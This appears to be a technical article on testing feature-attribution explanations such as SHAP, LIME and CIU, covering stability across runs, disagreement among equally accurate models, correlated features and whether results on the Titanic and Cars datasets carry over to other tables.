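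The researchers ran a harder test in Crafter, a computer game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three players with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking. Two players may do the same thing in the same situation for different reasons, so knowing how the game works isn't enough to explain either player's actions. In 41 scenarios, the evaluator again used each explanation to predict what the player would do in altered situations, and the researchers ran the player in those situations to check. FAX scored 0.46, the best of the other systems 0.20, and the language model without tools 0.14.

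The gain seems to come from checking claims against the player. When Kim and colleagues replaced this step with a general instruction to reconsider the draft, the score was only 0.18. But the comparison somewhat favours FAX, because FAX tests its claims by editing the situation and the evaluator scores them the same way. They acknowledge that an explanation made of a few simple, already tested claims may receive easier tests. They also didn't run a study with human participants or give a competing system the same number of extra queries to the player.

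In the same experiment, a language model read the explanations and scored them for informativeness, relevance and fluency. FAX without its checking step got 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99, about the same as the full system or slightly better, although its faithfulness score was 0.17. These grades measure something close to plausibility, and in this case they did not reflect the fact that most of the predicted actions were wrong.

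Language models can also explain their own predictions. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) asked a model to classify points in 20 two-dimensional datasets and to state the rule it was using. It then compared the boundary implied by the stated rule with the model's behaviour, and describes the results as "mixed, but mostly cautionary". In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to edit the question, then compare the concepts that changed the answer with those that the explanation implies were influential. They warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead people to trust a model too much.

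*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such explanations help predict a model's behaviour. In its test, an observer predicts the model's answer to a related question, once with the explanation and once without. This is a sensible control because the observer has the same general knowledge both times. In the Titanic dataset, an observer who already expects women to survive would gain nothing from being told so.

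To test a language-model explainer on the Titanic data, a tester could reverse every label before training, so that the classifier learns that women died and men survived. The classifier would be just as accurate on the reversed data, but every familiar survival pattern would be reversed. Shuffling the labels would leave no clear pattern to explain, and removing one feature would leave the others working as expected. If the explainer still lists being female as a factor that raised a passenger's predicted chance of survival, changing only the passenger's sex and rerunning the classifier will usually show that the explanation is wrong.

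## Whether a result repeats with a new run, model or dataset

The typical Titanic demonstration shows one chart from one run of the explanation software, on one trained model and one dataset, so it can't show whether the result would repeat. A tester can change the run, the model or the dataset separately, and a result that fails to repeat has a different cause in each case.

### A new run

Software that estimates attributions by random sampling gives slightly different values on each run. Främling measured this by explaining the same cases 50 times with CIU, sampled Shapley values and LIME. His clearest case is the linear function from the worked example with every feature at 0.5, where all the true influences are zero. CIU gave identical values in all 50 runs, but the Shapley values and LIME coefficients fell on both sides of zero, so a feature's influence could look positive in one run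 and negative in the next. Främling and colleagues had earlier concluded that LIME's results "tend not to be coherent nor stable".

Averaged over the 50 runs, the Shapley values lie between −0.001 and 0.004, so the estimates are about right on average and only the single runs are noisy. The size of the noise is predictable. For x1, which has a weight of 0.4, each random draw contributes 0.4 × (0.5 − z), where z is the value of x1 in a randomly chosen row. These contributions have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the standard deviation of the average of 100 draws is about 0.012. Halving it requires four times as many draws, and reducing it to 0.001 requires about 15,000.

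LIME's averages are also close to zero, although x1 should get about −0.07 at 0.5 with the package's default bins. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

When the true value is zero, noise of any size will make the estimate positive in about half the runs and negative in the rest. Främling chose near-average cases because they show the difference between importance and influence most clearly, but these cases also make sampling error look as bad as it can. For Johnny D, noise won't change the sign of a large bar such as the one for age, but it could change the sign of small ones, such as the 0.011 for siblings and spouses.

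Exact computation removes this noise. The linear function has only 16 subsets of features. On Titanic, filling in the missing features from all 2,179 rows for each of the 128 subsets takes about 279,000 predictions, a modest amount of computation for a forest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for tree-based models in polynomial rather than exponential time. Främling left model-specific methods like this out of his comparison. His result therefore applies to one sampler at one sample size and doesn't show that Shapley values themselves are unstable.

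CIU also has sampling error, but not on the linear function, where the ends of each feature's range give the exact minimum and maximum. A forest's output can rise and fall as the fare changes, so its minimum and maximum can lie between the ends of the range. Fares run from 0 to 512 pounds, so if CIU draws 100 fares uniformly at random, only about ten fall below 50 pounds, where most of the real fares are. That may be why the published utility of the boy's fare varies between 0.28 and 0.43.

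Some instability remains however many samples the software draws. LIME's coefficients still jump when a feature's value crosses the edge of a bin, and more samples only make the estimate of that jump more precise. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) gives another example, in which a random forest trained on the Titanic data predicts a 96% chance of survival for one passenger. Methods that reveal the features one at a time assign them different contributions depending on the order, which suggests that the features interact. Shapley values average over the orders, so they give the same answer every time but don't show the interaction.

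Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. A program that ignored the model and always printed 0.5 for sex, 0.3 for class and 0.2 for age would score perfectly on stability, because its output would never vary between runs or when a passenger's fare changed slightly. A good explanation also has to change where the model's output changes. A random forest's output moves in steps, so a small change in the input should sometimes change the explanation.

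### A new model

Främling's 50 runs apparently all explained the same trained forest, so they don't show what would happen with another one. Forests in his papers give the boy a 61%, 64% and 67% chance of survival, and one in Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook gives him 42%. The textbook also fits the same four types of model in Python, and *Datasets and models* reports that the Python forest gives him 37%.

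| Model | Boy, R | Boy, Python | Henry, R | Henry, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Random forest | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Support vector machine | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Models disagree unusually strongly about the boy, the most popular test case on Titanic. Their predictions for him span 62 percentage points, compared with 25 for Henry. This is probably because the data contain very few people like the boy. Dawson's figures include 175 men in first class but only five boys, so a prediction for him depends heavily on how each type of model generalizes from less similar passengers.

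The explanations have to differ as well. If the average prediction is about 0.32, the boy's Shapley values must add up to about −0.10 for the support vector machine and +0.52 for the Python boosting model. Their charts will therefore show very different chances of survival for the same boy, though each can be a correct explanation of its own model.

The textbook doesn't show which model is best, because it fits every model to all 2,207 rows without a test set. Its focus is on how the models reach their predictions rather than how accurate they are. Even with a test set, Titanic is too small to show which model is best. Främling's forest was right on 81.1% of a test set of about 545 people. The standard error is √(0.811 × 0.189 / 545), or 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 77.8% to 84.4%. The rule "females live, males die", which is right for 78% of the people in Dawson's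 table, falls at the bottom edge of that interval.

Comparing two models on the same test rows is somewhat more precise, because only the rows that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. With 55 such rows, a difference in accuracy of less than about 2.7 points could easily be chance. Narrowing the interval for a single model to ±1 point would take about 5,900 test rows, well over twice the number of people aboard the Titanic.

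### Equally good models, different features

A Rashomon set is the set of models whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best. It is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *VAR* (2025) credits Leo Breiman with first discussing the idea, and cites theoretical work showing that noisy data lead to large Rashomon sets and that finite data make several indistinguishably good models inevitable. Titanic is noisy, since people with identical records could live or die. Cars has no noise, and its table contains every possible combination of feature values.

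Correlated features are the simplest reason that equally good models can differ in the importance they assign to each feature. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated data in which the label depends only on x1, then varied the correlation between x1 and a second feature, x2. They trained a decision tree and a random forest on 1,000 cases. Without label noise, both models were always 100% accurate, but they divided the importance between x1 and x2 quite differently.

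| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Decision tree: x1, x2 | Random forest: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.83, 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.61, 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.51 |

When two features, x1 and x2, are similar and x1 is enough to predict the outcome, a single decision tree can use x1 alone. A random forest usually limits each split to a random selection of the features, so some of its trees use x2 instead, which works better the more closely it resembles x1. On Titanic, a forest could divide importance between fare and class in the same way. An evaluator who expects class to matter most would then approve of an explanation of one model and reject an equally good explanation of the other.

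*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two correlated columns play interchangeable roles in the data, no attribution ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Take a model that relies more on one of the columns, and swap the two before they enter it. The resulting model has the same expected error, but the columns' attributions are swapped. A ranking that is faithful to both models must put the columns in opposite orders, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is either wrong about one of the models or leaves the columns tied, which makes it incomplete.

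The theorem does not apply when features are uncorrelated, when training always produces the same model, or when the algorithm has a built-in preference for certain features. The features in Cars are uncorrelated, so a result on Cars may repeat from model to model much better than it would on other data. Titanic fits the theorem less exactly, because fare and class are correlated but not interchangeable.

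Two models can make the same predictions but have contradictory explanations, though it is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that predict the same class for every case in a dataset. At an agreement threshold of 0.5, SHAP attributions materially contradict each other in 35.4% of the pairs. The paper traces this to the type of model. Checking a result on five random forests is therefore a weaker test than checking it on a random forest and a logistic regression.

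*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) makes a stronger claim but supports it with weaker evidence. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from independent features, using the formula 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation. He trained five types of model on these data, all with low error, and computed a SHAP importance for each feature.

| Feature | The formula itself | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
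|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilisation | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

Li points out that even the order of importance can differ between the models. All five models rank inquiries first and history second, and only delinquencies and utilisation, whose true values are 24 and 25, ever change places. He adds that the divergence "can only grow" for more complex relationships, but he doesn't test that in this experiment. The experiment is better evidence that accurate models agree closely when the features are independent and the function is simple.

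A user may also need the explanations of two equally accurate models to differ. Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should show how the models in a Rashomon set differ, and should be the same only when the models work in the same way. On that view, a method would be failing if it produced identical charts for the scrambled-column model and the ordinary Titanic model.

Different explanation methods can also produce conflicting charts for the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement between explanations and used their answers to define a set of measures. Of those interviewed, 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The paper leaves the reasons to later research, but the linear example shows that methods can disagree because they report different quantities,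 even when each is computed correctly.

Ayad and colleagues use two measures of this kind. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both. In Främling's results for Johnny D, the three longest bars are age, class and sex for the Shapley values, and sex, age and port for LIME, so feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. Two random rankings of seven features would have an average feature agreement of 3/7, so chance could account for much of the overlap.

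*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also measures overlap. It compares the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features across neural networks that perform almost equally well but were trained with different randomness. These cutoffs suit datasets with many features, but on Titanic even the top 25% is fewer than two features.

### Retraining on resampled data

A tester who has only one dataset can imitate new data by bootstrapping, which means drawing rows from that dataset at random with replacement. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) did this 100 times on each of four synthetic datasets whose relevant features they knew. They selected the top features using two global methods based on the Shapley value: Shapley effects, which measure contributions to the model's output, and SAGE,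 which measures contributions to its performance. For the boosted-tree model XGBoost, they also compared the usual average of absolute SHAP values.

They expected the results to depend on the number of smaller-class cases per feature. The table gives the stability of the selected features. A score of 1 is perfect, and they count anything above 0.75 as excellent.

| Model, smaller-class cases per feature | Shapley effects | SAGE | Average absolute SHAP |
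|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, about 5 | 0.81 | 0.74 | not tested |
| Logistic regression, about 18 | 0.85 | 0.82 | not tested |
| XGBoost, 100 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| XGBoost, 200 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

With 100 cases per feature, the methods almost never recovered the right set of features from XGBoost. With 200, Shapley effects and SAGE usually recovered it, but average SHAP values rarely did. XGBoost's test scores were perfect in both settings, so test accuracy could not be used to detect when the selected features were wrong.

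The logistic regression results also show that a stable method can be wrong. With about five cases per feature, a simple greedy search had the highest stability of any method, 0.88, but no method consistently found the right features.

Titanic has about 700 survivors and seven features, which gives about 100 survivors per feature, or about 75 if a quarter of the rows go into a test set. That is enough for logistic regression by the usual rule of thumb of 10 to 15 per feature, but too few for XGBoost by Wallsberger and colleagues' standard. The comparison is rough because they used only two processes to generate their data, and they warn that correlations, noise and missing values might change the results.

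A tester can check a claim such as "Shapley values over-emphasise age" by repeating the comparison on many models. They could train 50 forests with different random seeds, add a few models of other types, and keep those whose accuracy is indistinguishable from the best. If one method gives age more weight than another in all of them, the difference probably comes from the methods. If it does so in only half, the published chart mostly reflected the particular forest used. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a dashboard that does part of this for software that trains many models automatically. It shows the top three features of each model in the set and the range of predictions for each case. Some complex models are missing from the comparison because the software provides no feature importances for them.

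### Thirty-two other datasets

Pereira and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether results carry over to other tables. They took 32 classification datasets and trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on each. The tables have between 748 and 76,000 rows and between 4 and 1,776 features, with an average of about 93 features. (The printed averages work out to whole numbers only if there were 31 datasets, so one may be missing from the summary.)

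They explained each model with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and reports how much the output changes. LIME and Kernel SHAP each used 200 artificial cases. The researchers then scored the explanations on five measures:

- faithfulness estimate: how well the attributions match the changes in the prediction when features change, from −1 to 1;
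- selectivity: how quickly the output falls as the most important features go, from 0 to 1;
- average sensitivity: how much the explanation changes, on average, over 20 slightly altered copies of the case;
- maximum sensitivity: the largest such change;
- complexity: how widely the explanation spreads its attributions, measured by entropy, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is feature j's share of the total.

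For each dataset, they chose up to five cases per class that all three models got right and up to five per class that all three got wrong. They grouped the results into bands by the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. For the cases that all three models got right, the table gives the mean results in the lowest band, the highest band and the band with the most results. Higher is better for faithfulness, which the paper prints with the sign reversed, and lower is better for the other measures.

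| Method and F1 band | Faithfulness | Selectivity | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 50–55% | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2.56 |
| LIME, 70–75% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 3.41 |
| LIME, 95–100% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 4.21 |
| Kernel SHAP, 50–55% | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 1.88 | 2.70 |
| Kernel SHAP, 70–75% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 1.77 | 3.61 |
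| Kernel SHAP, 95–100% | 0.28 | 0.29 | 1.40 | 1.83 | 4.49 |
| Feature ablation, 50–55% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 1.85 |
| Feature ablation, 70–75% | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 2.04 |
| Feature ablation, 95–100% | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 1.48 | 2.28 |

Feature ablation's high faithfulness is expected, because the measure changes features in much the same way as the method does. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer selectivity for comparing feature ablation with the other two methods. The three methods have almost the same selectivity in every band.

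LIME had the lowest faithfulness in most bands, but the paper calls it the most robust method. This is true for maximum sensitivity, where LIME has the best mean in all ten bands. On average sensitivity, feature ablation does better than LIME in five bands. LIME's figures also can't all come from the same altered copies, because its mean maximum change is smaller than its mean average change in three bands. Feature ablation has the worst single result, a maximum sensitivity of 72.6 among cases that every model got wrong.

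Explanation quality differed little overall between correctly classified and misclassified cases. LIME's faithfulness was higher for correctly classified cases in eight of the ten bands, but in the top band it was 0.25 for those cases and 0.50 for the misclassified ones. More accurate models didn't have better explanations, and sensitivity tended to rise with the F1 score. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features matter more than accuracy.

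Their main numerical evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between complexity and the number of features. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the highest possible complexity is the natural logarithm of the number of features, which is 1.95 for Titanic and 7.48 for a table with 1,776 features. LIME's average complexity in the top band was 4.21, equivalent to an even spread over about 67 features, which would be impossible on Titanic. Dividing each score by its highest possible value would have made the comparison fairer. The other four measures had weaker correlations.

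The fixed 200 samples may explain more of the measured lack of robustness. With seven features, there are only 128 subsets, so Kernel SHAP could cover all of them. With 93 features, it has about two samples for each attribution it must estimate, and with 1,776 it has far fewer samples than attributions. Its explanations would then change from run to run even for an unaltered case, and the sensitivity score would count that as a lack of robustness. Recomputing each explanation for the unaltered case would have separated this variation from the effect of altering the case, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

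Scores varied a great deal between datasets in the study, but it can't show which property of a dataset is responsible, because real tables differ in many ways at once. Ayad and colleagues were better placed to answer that question because they used synthetic data, in which they varied correlation, noise and class balance. The attributions changed with these properties. Methods that fit a simple local model assigned too much importance to irrelevant features, and a method that follows the paths through the trees was sensitive to noise.

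### From seven features to hundreds

A table with 93 features has about 10²⁸ feature subsets, compared with 128 for Titanic, so exact Shapley values are impractical to compute unless the model allows a shortcut such as TreeSHAP. Without exact values, a tester can't measure the sampling error directly and has to infer it from repeated runs.

The number of feature pairs that could be correlated also grows quickly with the number of features. Seven features make 21 pairs, 93 make 4,278, and 1,776 make about 1.6 million. When two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can differ in how they use them, and interventional methods can create impossible combinations of their values. Choosing between interventional and conditional Shapley values makes no difference on Cars, but with strongly correlated features the two can produce contradictory charts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*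 gives the example of credit scoring, where age, length of time as a customer and account balance tend to rise together.

Nobody can check 93 what-if plots by eye for every case, let alone the plots for pairs. Readers also have no prior expectations about most of the columns, so they aren't tempted to judge a chart by intuition, but they also can't notice when something has gone wrong.

Researchers who compare predictive models have begun to move away from convenient datasets. *TabArena* (2025) collected the datasets from 13 earlier benchmark studies, 1,053 when counted by name, and kept only those that represent realistic prediction tasks that practitioners would want to solve. Pereira and colleagues, who drew their datasets from TabArena, report that it kept 51 and that the reasons for exclusion included duplication, synthetic data and poor quality. TabArena's curators stopped checking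 a dataset once it clearly met one reason for exclusion. They call the result "necessary, but imperfect", publish their notes and invite other researchers to dispute their decisions.

Neither Titanic nor Cars looks like a good candidate by these criteria, because predicting who survived the Titanic has no practical use and a rule generated every row of Cars. But the criteria are for comparing predictive models, and testing explanations has different requirements. Excluding synthetic tables also excludes those with a published rule that an explanation can be checked against. A sensible evaluation would use Cars to find errors and curated tables to find out how common they are.

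### Which results carry over

A failure on one small, fully known case is enough to refute any general claim that covers it, without tests on more datasets. For a car with two seats and low safety, CIU gives both features zero importance. This refutes the claim that a feature with zero importance played no part in the prediction. Adding a hundred more columns to the table would not change those zeros.

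*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) trained a random forest on Titanic data that included an irrelevant ID column. SHAP values gave the ID a non-zero importance, while the paper describes permutation importance as "not fooled". It argues that the SHAP result would violate missingness, one of the conditions that Shapley values are supposed to meet. But missingness is about absent features, and the forest had the ID and probably split on it, since a column with so many distinct values makes it easy to fit noise. The example refutes the claim that a feature with a high SHAP value helps to predict survival on new data, but not the claim that SHAP describes the forest.

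Some failures come from the small dataset. LIME's coarse grouping of passengers by their number of parents and children aboard was probably caused by the many zeros in that column, and a column with more varied values wouldn't have this problem. A failure will recur on other datasets that share its cause, so the tester has to find the cause before generalising.

Success on a few datasets is weak evidence that a method will succeed on others. A method that passes on two randomly sampled datasets could still fail on up to 78% of all datasets, at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. If it passes on 32, the limit drops to 9%. Titanic and Cars are also not a random sample. Researchers choose them because they are small, clean and familiar, and a method is more likely to pass on such tables than on the ones where people will use it.
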